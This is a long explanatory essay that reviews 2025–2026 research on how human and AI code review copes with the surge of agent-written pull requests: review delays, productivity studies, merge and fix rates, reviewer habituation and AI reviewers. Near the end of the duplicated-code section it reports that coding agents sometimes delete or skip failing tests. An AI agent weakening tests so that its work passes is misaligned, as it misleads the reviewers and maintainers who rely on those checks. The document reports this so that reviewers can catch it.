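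Some code takes less time than this to review, as Baum and colleagues' experiment suggested for code that has only been moved. But a team whose output triples must still spend more hours on review, read faster, leave changes waiting or merge some of them unread.

### Where the changes wait

At Meta, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell during the year of growth, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review.

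*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because more developers were active too, the company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The number of lines per reviewer may therefore have risen to about three and a half times its earlier level,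 although multiplying by a median gives only a rough figure.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19 to 84 percent. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handles 310. People review about 211 of those, up from 89, but the number that no person reviews has grown roughly ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

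Pull requests labelled as written by AI also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. He and colleagues think this happened because writing sped up and reviewing didn't. They regard the company's gains from AI as an upper bound for the industry, because it had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, where AI helped most.

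Open-source projects can't order more people to review code. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

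Lamb used to feel that anyone who had learned enough to submit a change deserved a careful review, because that work showed commitment to the project. Now a short instruction to an agent is enough to produce one, and submitting a change takes much less effort than reviewing it. The effort of writing changes used to limit how many arrived, and that limit has largely gone.

Size may be another reason agents' changes wait. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports that AI-generated pull requests wait 4.6 times as long as others before a reviewer starts on them. A quarter of agent-written pull requests have 408 lines or more, compared with 157 for those written without AI. At 150 lines an hour, a reviewer would need nearly three hours to read 408 lines and about one to read 157, so a busy reviewer may well start with the shorter pull request.

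*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, and is weaker evidence than measurements from hundreds of companies.

### Hundreds of companies before and after adopting agents

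The largest study of review delays is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software shows companies what their engineers are doing. The software combines records of code changes and reviews with calendars, staff lists, use of AI tools and entries in Jira, a program for tracking tasks.

Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose one company adopts agents in March and is writing 50 percent more code by September, while a similar company without agents is writing 15 percent more. The second company's growth is roughly what the first would have had without agents, so the estimated effect of agents is the difference, 35 percentage points. The design is "staggered" because companies adopt at different times, and a late adopter can serve as a comparison until it adopts agents.

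The estimate is right only if the two companies would have developed in the same way without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and trials take much longer at some companies than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. This only partly solves the problem, because if a company buys agents just as it begins an ambitious new product, the estimate would still overstate how productive the agents are.

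The paper has more than one published version, with different samples and results. The November figures are as given in Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Software Architektur im Stream's German podcast episode on the study, *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), gives the same number of firms.

| | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
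| Recorded work events | About 300 million | 445 million |
| Period | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
| Effect of agents on lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Effect on pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Effect on completed Jira tasks | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |

In the August version, older AI assistants that suggest code while a programmer types had much smaller effects than agents. The estimated increases were 12 percent in lines of code and 5 percent in pull requests, and neither was statistically significant. Agents clearly increased the amount of code, but Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in completed tasks or in epics, Jira's name for whole features or projects. They could rule out agents raising output by more than 12 percent.

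Bigger tasks do not appear to explain why the number of completed tasks stayed the same. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and the average prediction did not change. They attribute the lack of growth to review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The increase in revision requests suggests that the code itself was harder to approve, since a longer queue alone would not make reviewers ask for more corrections.

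The November estimate for completed tasks, 13.7 percent, is higher than the 12 percent that the August version had ruled out. The difference could come from the five additional months of data, when agents were better and companies had more practice with them, or from the change in the set of firms. In both versions, the amount of code grew much more than the number of completed tasks.

Woodruff gives figures for review from the November version. The time from submitting a pull request to approval rose 56.1 percent. The wait for a reviewer to begin grew 59.9 percent, and the review itself took 58.5 percent longer. The total rose slightly less than either part, so the three averages probably cover somewhat different sets of changes. Reviewers also wrote 38.6 percent more comments per change.

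Companies responded by moving people from writing code to reviewing it. The time spent on coding fell by an estimated 22.7 percent, and the time spent on review rose by 43.4 percent. Lines of code grew by 44 percent, almost the same percentage, so the average line got about as much human review time as before. The software company that He and colleagues studied instead had AI review most changes and people review a smaller share. In the November data, 79.1 percent of firms also had AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

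Hiring more reviewers would not quickly shorten the wait. Reviewers who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of reviews, and figures from Microsoft reported by Czerwonka and colleagues suggest that a newcomer's comments are less useful at first.

The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly after companies adopted agents. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams using AI approve changes without really reading them, but withdrew that claim. Woodruff now thinks the slow reviews show that review still works as a safeguard under a heavy load. Pull requests rose 35.7 percent while finished work rose 13.7 percent, and Woodruff attributes the gap to reviewers catching problems and sending changes back.

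The gap may come partly from reviewers, but also from changes that are still waiting, tasks that programmers now split into more pull requests, and code that nobody needed. The bug reports are more encouraging. If each developer's reports stayed level while the amount of code rose by 44 percent, reports per line fell by about 31 percent. Reviewers and tests may have caught more defects, agents may write more lines for the same job, or users may not have found the defects yet. Heartbleed stayed hidden for more than two years, and much of the agents' code in these data is only months old.

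Woodruff worries most about the same version's simulation of the next five years. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises 341.4 percent. Managers who see those numbers will want faster approvals, which they can get either by making changes smaller and tests better or by asking reviewers to check less.

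### Why eight times the code produces little more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the increase in code carries through to product releases. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and submit pull requests, and used Microsoft's records to see when people started using AI tools. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier, then compared what the two did next.

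Demirer and colleagues compared against the year before because many developers who seem not to use AI today use it privately, which would make them a poor comparison group. But anything else that changed between the two years can look like an effect of AI, so they repeated the comparison with coding tools that don't use AI.

They studied three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents edit files while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents take a task and come back with a finished pull request. For developers who adopted all three, activity grew by these factors:

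| Measure of activity | After adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

For interactive agents alone, the increases were 741 percent in lines of code, 65 percent in pull requests and 20 percent in releases.

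Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which software passes through a series of stages. At each stage, people combine the output of the previous stage with effort of their own, such as reviewing or deciding what to build. If the output of the previous stage grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

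Here θ is the weight of the earlier output compared with human effort, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is large, a company with plenty of code can manage with little human effort. If σ is zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, just as extra steering wheels don't produce extra cars. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

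With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. Suppose code and human effort have equal weight, so θ is 0.5, and agents write eight times as much code:

G = (0.5 × 8⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

Eight times as much code raises output by only 26 percent. Doubling the code would raise it by 21 percent, and no amount of code would raise it by more than 26 percent. But if people also put in 40 percent more work at this stage, output would rise by about 76 percent.

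Equal weights are only an illustration. A blog post about the study, *Productivity Effects Across Generations of AI Coding Tools*, reports that a weight of about 0.75 best fits the autocomplete data. At that weight, eight times the code raises the next stage's output by 58 percent. Five steps separate lines of code from releases, and each shrinks the gain further.

Autocomplete is a useful test of the model because it helps only with writing code. It raised the number of lines by 228 percent. Applying the formula once for each step, with a weight of 0.75 each time, predicts 30 percent more commits and 9 percent more releases, close to the measured increases of 36 and 10 percent. The test is not independent, however, because the researchers chose the parameters to fit these data. Interactive agents raised the number of lines by 741 percent, and the same calculation again predicts 9 percent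 more releases. The measured increase was 20 percent, which suggests that agents also help people with later stages, as Demirer and colleagues conclude.

The study is weaker evidence about code review in particular, although *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood's summary for MIT's business school, calls human bottlenecks "the culprit". The biggest drop, from 17.3 times as many lines of code to 3.9 times as many files, happens before anybody submits a pull request. This may be because agents write longer code for the same job. Review can explain only the later drop, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases, and part of that drop has other causes. For example, many projects release new versions on a schedule, however much code has accumulated.

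Faster review would also not guarantee that people use the extra software. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps had appeared since mid-2025 across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four.

### Whether more failures reach users

Faros AI, another company that sells software for tracking engineers' work, has published much more worrying numbers. According to Hyrax's summary, Faros used data on 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams to compare the period when each organisation used AI least with the period when it used AI most. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9 percent, and incidents per pull request rose by 242.7 percent.

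The increases of 57.9 percent in incidents and 242.7 percent in incidents per pull request can't both be based on the same total number of incidents. If they were, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet Faros also reports that developers completed 33.7 percent more tasks. If pull requests had grown at that rate too, incidents per pull request would have risen by only 18 percent.

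One possible explanation is that Faros calculated the change for each organisation and then averaged the results. For example, if a small company goes from one incident per 100 pull requests to five, its rate rises by 400 percent. If a large company stays at 100 incidents per 10,000 pull requests, the average increase is 200 percent, but the two companies together have only 4 percent more incidents. The two figures might also cover different organisations. Either way, the rise in monthly incidents is the safer number to use.

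An increase of 57.9 percent is still hard to reconcile with Chen and Stratton's finding in November that bug reports per developer hardly changed. The results may differ partly because the two companies count different things. A bug report in Jira can be about something as small as a misaligned button, which would not count as an incident. If agents make small mistakes less often but serious ones more often, incidents can rise while bug reports stay level. Hiring more developers would also raise Faros's monthly total, but not a figure per developer.

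At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times its earlier level, but the number of pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so reverts made up a smaller share of pull requests. AI therefore appears to have increased reverts if they are counted per developer, but reduced them if they are counted per pull request.

The comparisons also differ. A company's heaviest AI use is usually its most recent. By then the company may have more customers and a more complicated product, and its staff may be better at recording incidents. Faros compares before and after, so it attributes any effects of these changes to AI. Chen and Stratton subtract changes that also occurred at companies that had not yet adopted agents.

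At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests per developer rose by 109 percent in a before-and-after comparison, but the main estimate was 46 percent when the researchers compared AI users with colleagues in the same month. They point out that the smaller number may leave out some real effects of AI, such as better models that helped everybody, so the true effect could lie anywhere between the two. Faros reports an unusually large increase in finished work, 66.2 percent more epics per developer, so its method may be inflating the gains as well as the harm.

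The companies themselves may also differ. Firms in the Jellyfish data adopted AI to varying degrees and typically spent more time on review, while Faros singled out the months of heaviest use. Defects could escape more often at companies where reviewers can't keep up with the volume of code, and an average across all adopters would hide this. A study of one such company by He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that were reverts, but it did not measure incidents.

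To settle the question, researchers would need to know which change caused each incident, whether an agent wrote that change, and whether a person had reviewed it. Meta has some of this information because it tracks which diffs cause production incidents. It also uses a model that predicts a diff's risk of causing an incident to help decide which diffs can land without a human reviewer.

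## 2025 to 2026: How carefully people review code written by agents

Companies usually keep their review records private, but anyone can see who reviewed a change to an open-source project on GitHub. Most research on how people review agents' code uses AIDev, a dataset of about 930,000 pull requests from five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. It has detailed records for 33,596 of them, from projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). Nearly all date from the first seven months of 2025, so they reflect older agents and projects that were only starting to deal with agents' code.

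### How many agent changes get a review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review, by a person or an AI, for 20,621 of these pull requests, or 61 percent. Of the other 12,975, AI alone reviewed 7,625, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. People therefore reviewed 5,350 pull requests, or 16 percent of the total. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, give 61 percent as the share without human review, but that share is 84 percent.

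These numbers make human review look rarer than it was. Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they can't tell whether somebody read it and approved it silently. At Google, most changes received no comment except the approval, even when people wrote all the code.

The choice of projects matters even more. AIDev also includes a sample of human-written pull requests. In the projects with both kinds, people took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of the human-written ones. In the remaining projects, 74 percent of the agents' pull requests had no review at all. The dataset has no human-written pull requests from those projects, so it can't show whether their developers review each other's code more often.

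In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 26 percent of people's comments on the agent-written ones were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 2 percent on the human-written ones. Duma and colleagues also count "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review, so the remaining comments weren't all careful criticism either.

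Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that the same account had submitted and merged the pull request for 77.5 percent of merged agent changes, compared with 57.6 percent of human ones. Many agents work under a developer's own account, so this often means that the developer who launched the agent also accepted its work. Duma and colleagues found that bots or AI had created 1,044 of the 6,618 pull requests labeled as human in AIDev, which makes the comparison somewhat imprecise.

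### Whether the person who launched the agent counts as a reviewer

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses the history of 2,860 GitHub projects up to February 2026, a period long enough to show changes in review habits. Each project had at least one pull request by an agent and one by a person. The researchers included only merged changes and did not count reviews by AI alone.

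The share of agents' changes merged without review fell from more than 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 12 percent in February 2026, slightly below the human rate of about 14 percent. Most of the drop came from a minority of projects, since the typical project merged almost nothing without review in any month. In May 2025, 34 percent of the projects with agent changes merged all of them without review, compared with 13 percent in February 2026.

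Agents' changes also took longer to merge. The median rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, while the median for human changes rose from about five hours to eight. Reviewers may have been reading agents' code more carefully, or the changes may have spent longer in a queue.

The 12 percent can't be compared directly with the 61 percent from AIDev, because Duma and colleagues included pull requests that nobody merged, counted reviews by AI, and had no data after the summer of 2025.

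A more important problem is that Agarwal and colleagues count a change as reviewed even if the only person who commented was the one who launched the agent. They also sorted the merged changes by who took part:

| Average share of a project's merged changes | Agents' changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| No person took part in a review | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who launched the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
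| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

(The no-review shares are higher here because each project counts equally, whatever its size, and the averages include the early months.)

Agents' code gets either much less or much more review than human code in these records, depending on who counts as the author. If the person who launched the agent is the author, someone else took part in reviewing 25 percent of agents' changes, compared with 48 percent of human changes. If the agent is the author, review by the person who launched it also counts, and the figure for agents' changes rises to 66 percent.

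The 25 percent is the relevant figure for independent review, which excludes anyone who instructed the agent. The person who instructed the agent didn't write the code, so they may notice slips that an author would overlook. But if they misunderstood the task, their instructions and their review will probably contain the same mistake. For example, a programmer who forgets that an online shop's checkout page has its own copy of the delivery rule won't tell the agent to change that copy or notice that the agent left it unchanged.

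### Whether reviewers relax with repetition

People might also become less careful as they get used to agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Habituation at the Gate* with 400 people from AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. They compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. Across all 11,429 reviews, the share ending in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent.

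The change was larger between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. Approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. While 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so, and the rest didn't change.

In the same projects, approvals of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code. Easier changes don't seem to explain the rise in approvals of agents' pull requests either, because those pull requests didn't get smaller over the period.

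Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more changes but comment as much as before. That doesn't follow, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The code may have improved during 2025, since the agents received updates and developers may have learned to give them clearer instructions. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, so they can't tell complacency from justified trust.

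The researchers tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date, and found that experience explained more of the rise in approvals. This is some evidence against the explanation that the agents had generally improved. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the test is weak.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, examined 10,104 comments by the same reviewers. The comments were as varied as before, and as likely to mention specific code and to request action. Their average length barely changed, from 17.6 words to 17.5. Reviewers commented less often, but they seem to have been paying attention when they did, since inattention might have made their comments vaguer or more repetitive.

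The habituation result is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that review of agents' changes became more common, although they present the two as opposites. A project may have people review more of its agents' changes while each regular reviewer approves them more readily. The two findings also cover periods that barely overlap. The habituation data end in July 2025, when the share of agents' changes that got no review had only begun to fall.

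Reviewers say they are stricter with code written by agents. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. For AI-written ones, 61 percent said they required more evidence before approving. If they still had doubts, 44 percent would block an AI-written change, while 19 percent would block a human-written one. They also trusted tests less for AI-written code. For such code, 55 percent considered working through the critical cases themselves enough evidence to approve it, compared with 28.5 percent for human-written code.

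People don't always act on such intentions. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision to a piece of code. The researchers varied whether the revision was labeled as written by a human or an AI, and found no clear effect on what people accepted. But people accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The survey answers could still be right, because a label in an experiment is a weaker signal than months of experience with a particular agent. But the result suggests that knowing an AI wrote the code may not be enough to keep a reviewer from missing errors in a large, complicated change.

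### What reviewers at Microsoft say has changed

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of how reviewing has changed inside a company. The paper doesn't name the company, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft and Newman did the research as an intern there. Newman interviewed 24 developers for 50 minutes each, most of them chosen because they reviewed more than almost anyone else in two large codebases. The team used the interviews to write a survey and emailed it to 28,130 people who had recently commented on a colleague's change. About 9 percent of them (2,590 people) gave usable answers between 29 July and 21 August 2026.

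The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing. Each person answered only part of the survey, and the questions about what had changed since AI began writing code went to people who had worked as developers before then. In this table, between 638 and 905 people answered each question about how often a problem happens, and between 242 and 317 answered each one about change:

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI / less often |
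|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% / 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% / 13% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% / 34% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% / 19% |
| I spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% / 25% |
| The description left out needed context | 33% | 20% / 47% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% / 26% |
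| The author could not explain or justify the change | 24% | 49% / 26% |

Large changes are the clearest problem. Reviewers in Baum and colleagues' experiment found a smaller share of the defects in large changes, so reviewers at Microsoft have reason to worry about thoroughness. One interviewee said colleagues in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review".

A newer problem is that some authors can't explain their own changes. Reviewers used to be able to ask an author why they had written a line a certain way, and the answer might reveal a mistake. Now, according to one interviewee, the author may reply that the AI did it and they left it like that. Some authors merely passed review comments on to an agent, so the reviewer was indirectly coaching the agent. Interviewees also used to read a change less closely if they knew its author usually wrote good code. That habit is no longer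 safe when they don't know how much of the code the author has read.

AI has also made some things better. Far more survey respondents said missing context in descriptions had become rarer than said it had become more common. Interviewees, however, complained that AI-written descriptions leave out why the author made a change, which may be why reviewers still spend extra time working out the reason. Respondents also said authors now ignored their comments less often, although interviewees reported the opposite. The interviewees had unusually heavy review loads, and some worked on old code that AI handles badly, so their complaints probably describe the worst conditions at the company.

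Seventy-one percent of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI removes many small faults before they see the code. Others no longer had time to check the details. The shift is riskier if AI reviewers miss low-level mistakes, and 54 percent of those who answered said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time.

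AI review was already common, and 82 percent of respondents had used it. Most of those asked thought it had made their reviews better (78 percent) and faster (68 percent). But people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than people who didn't, probably because people with too much to review are more likely to turn to AI. The survey can't show how they would have coped without it, so AI review may still have helped them.

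Newman and colleagues also asked which measures helped, apart from using AI to review. People could pick their top two from those they had used or seen:

| Measure | Used or seen in use | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own change before submitting it, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what they intended and decided | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
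| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be finished before anyone is asked to review it | 41% | 15% |
| The system blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| Training, or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

The most popular measures give more of the work to the author. Smart Bear's study at Cisco offers some support for this approach, since reviewers found hardly any defects in changes that authors had annotated beforehand, though the study couldn't establish why. Training may deserve more attention than its 10 percent suggests, because most people who had seen it put it in their top two, although those who had seen only one or two measures had little else to choose from.

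These results are all perceptions. People compared their current work with what they remembered, and those who were fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to reply. Reviewers can also misjudge how well they are doing, as the overconfident professionals in Basili and Selby's study did. The survey is good evidence that many developers find reviewing harder and more tiring, but it didn't measure whether they now miss a larger share of defects.

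### What turns up after the merge

The number of mistakes that people later have to fix is a more direct, though incomplete, measure of what reviewers let through. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied merged changes in AIDev projects with more than 500 stars. For each change, they looked for pull requests classed as fixes in the dataset that developers or agents had merged within the next 30 days and that edited at least one of the same files. Many of these were unrelated to the earlier change, so the researchers used an AI model, which they checked against human judgements, to pick out the ones that repaired it.

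Over the same period, 3.68 percent of agents' merged changes (74 of 2,012) needed such a fix, compared with 2.34 percent of human ones (95 of 4,063). Within the same projects, an agent's change was about 1.6 times as likely to need one, though the true odds could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.4 times as high. Half of the fixes arrived within a week.

The difference is 13 extra fixes per thousand changes, which a team could easily handle. But agents also increase the number of changes. If a team went from 1,000 human changes to 3,000 agent changes, its follow-up fixes would rise from about 23 to 110.

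The comparison may overstate how much worse agents' code is. AIDev contains only a sample of human-written pull requests, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues appear to have looked for fixes only within the dataset. Of the fixes they found, people made 89 percent of those to human changes, while 70 percent of those to agents' changes came from the agent that made the original change. If the sample is missing many human fixes, it undercounts fixes to human changes more than fixes to agents' changes. Agents also make small repairs easy, so developers may now fix flaws they would once have left alone.

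In both groups, a change without a recorded fix may still contain a defect, because some defects, such as Heartbleed, go unnoticed for far longer than 30 days.

### Duplicated code

Some problems don't cause a failure at first. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents write new code for jobs that existing code already does. That can leave a shop with two copies of its delivery rule. Both work on the day of the merge, but the next programmer to change the rule may update only one.

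The researchers used a model that turns each function (a named piece of code that does one job) into a list of numbers, so that functions doing similar things get similar numbers. For each pull request, they found the new function that most resembled an existing one and recorded how similar the two were, with 1 as the maximum. The average was 0.29 for agents, nearly twice the 0.15 for people.

This result comes from a single project, crewAI, with 617 pull requests. Both averages are low, perhaps because many pull requests added no new functions and scored zero. If so, part of the gap may exist only because agents add functions more often. At Microsoft, 39 percent of respondents said they saw code that reimplemented existing functions more often than before AI, and 26 percent said less often. This is weak evidence for the same pattern.

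Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier on reviewers' comments from a wider set of 3,858 pull requests. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted, than comments on human work. The researchers conclude that plausible-looking code lowers reviewers' guard. GitHub's advice article *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* goes further, telling developers that reviewers feel better about approving such code.

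The evidence doesn't support that. The researchers measured duplication in one project and emotions across many, so they didn't show that reviewers liked the particular changes that duplicated code. People may also see little point in being angry with a machine. Comments on agents' work were also sad more often, which is hard to interpret as approval.

Reviewers sometimes notice when a change ignores existing code. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, searched 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for names of functions, files and other items that already existed outside the change. A reviewer might, for instance, point to a function the agent should have used. Farrag found such references in 6.5 percent of comments, though the method misses many. They were more common in larger projects, but there was no reliable difference between agents' changes and human ones. If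 agents duplicate much more code than people do, reviewers don't seem to be pointing it out much more often.

GitHub recommends that reviewers search the project for an existing equivalent whenever an agent adds a helper function. It also warns that agents sometimes delete or skip failing tests, and advises reviewers to look for weakened tests before they read anything else. GitHub sells a coding agent and an AI reviewer, but following this advice takes little effort and doesn't require buying either.

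### How often projects accept agents' work

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers had merged 61 percent of 11,048 closed agent pull requests from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars. This may suggest that agents' code isn't generally poor, but in most cases the account that submitted the change also merged it, so the figure doesn't show how often the code passed an outside maintainer's judgement.

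Peralta and colleagues read 353 of the rejected pull requests to see what had gone wrong. In 36 percent of them, the agent had clearly failed, for example because its code didn't pass the tests. Another 31 percent were duplicates, abandoned work or other cases that gave little evidence about the code. Nobody gave a reason for rejecting the remaining 33 percent. If these shares hold for all the rejected pull requests among the 9,799 from which the researchers drew their sample, then between 13 and 25 percent of the 9,799 failed because of the agent, depending on how many of the unexplained rejections were its fault.

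They also examined 364 merged pull requests and found no sign in 79 percent of them that a reviewer had asked for a correction or made one. Reviewers had intervened in 29 of 49 Copilot changes but only 1 of 167 Codex changes. Better code probably doesn't explain a gap that large. Developers may have checked Codex's code before opening the pull request, or the projects that used Codex may have reviewed changes less carefully. A high merge rate with few corrections can therefore mean good code or little scrutiny, and the public record often doesn't show which.

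### Whether people who stop writing code get worse at reviewing it

Reviewers will catch agents' mistakes only if they keep the ability to recognise them. Agarwal and colleagues list the loss of reviewing skill among the possible costs of AI. They based their theory of how agents affect review on 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions, mostly by practitioners. The theory includes a feedback loop in which people who are short of time review less thoroughly, learn less about the code, and so review even less thoroughly the next time. The researchers present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

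The evidence that a reviewer's knowledge of the particular program matters is stronger than the evidence that general skill at reading code does. Czerwonka and colleagues reported that reviewers made more useful comments as they got to know the code. According to Farrag, Thongtanunam and colleagues found in 2016 that parts of a program had more defects after release when their reviewers lacked expertise in them. By contrast, years of programming experience mattered little in Basili and Selby's experiment.

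Someone who stops writing code could therefore remain a good reviewer by still reading the same program closely. Developers may even get more practice at review than before, since companies in Chen and Stratton's study moved working time from coding to review after adopting agents. But they may not learn much from skimming large changes. One interviewee at Microsoft said that people no longer had time to read and understand the code during review.

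In the survey there, half of the respondents said review had become less useful for learning new ways to code, while 28 percent disagreed. Sixty-two percent said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring. Forty-three percent said review had become less useful for understanding the codebase, and 38 percent disagreed.

Newcomers may be more at risk than experienced developers, who already know what a bad change looks like. Only 8 percent of the respondents had started reviewing after AI began writing code, and Newman and colleagues say little is known about whether they build up the same knowledge. To find out, researchers could have programmers who still write code and similar ones who have mostly stopped review code with the same planted defects, then test both groups again a year or two later.

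## How well AI reviewers find defects, and what happens when AI checks AI

Many companies now have AI review code changes before a colleague does, or instead of one. Developers at Microsoft who used AI review still reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. AI can read far more code than people can. Whether that makes up for the reading people no longer do depends on how many defects it finds and whether it finds the ones other checks miss.

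### How an AI reviewer works

Anthropic's documentation, *Code Review*, describes a tool that runs several AI agents when a developer opens a pull request. The agents read the change and the code around it at the same time, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks each candidate finding against what the code actually does and drops the wrong ones. The tool removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. It doesn't approve or block changes, whereas Meta uses AI review as one stage in deciding which diffs can land without a person.

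Suppose a programmer applies the online shop's new delivery rule to the basket page but forgets the checkout page. An agent could search the program for other mentions of the 50-dollar limit, find the old rule on the checkout page and report a possible defect. The verification step might then trace an order of exactly 50 dollars through both pages and confirm that they charge different amounts.

By default, Anthropic's tool looks for bugs and ignores formatting and missing tests. A team can change this by adding a file of instructions to its code. The instructions might require a test for every new feature of a certain kind, limit each review to five minor comments, or require each claim about the code's behaviour to cite a particular line. An average review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

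Researchers disagree about how much code the AI should see. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's reviewer, which can search the whole codebase and run the code. With this access, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the change. But in *SWE-PRBench* (2026), all eight models did worse as they were given more context. Those models received a fixed bundle of text, while OpenAI's could look up what it needed. SWE-PRBench also used human reviewers' comments as the answer key, so a model would get no credit for finding a bug nobody had mentioned.

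### Recall, precision and the cost of false alarms

Tests of AI reviewers usually report recall and precision, which *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) defines for code review. Recall, or the detection ratio, is the share of real defects that the AI finds. Precision is the share of the AI's findings that are real. If a week's changes contain 20 defects and the AI posts 16 comments, 8 of which each point to a different defect, its recall is 8/20, or 40 percent, and its precision is 8/16, or 50 percent.

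An AI that objected to every line would have perfect recall, but nobody could use it. Someone has to check each finding, and Trębacz and colleagues weigh that cost against the benefit:

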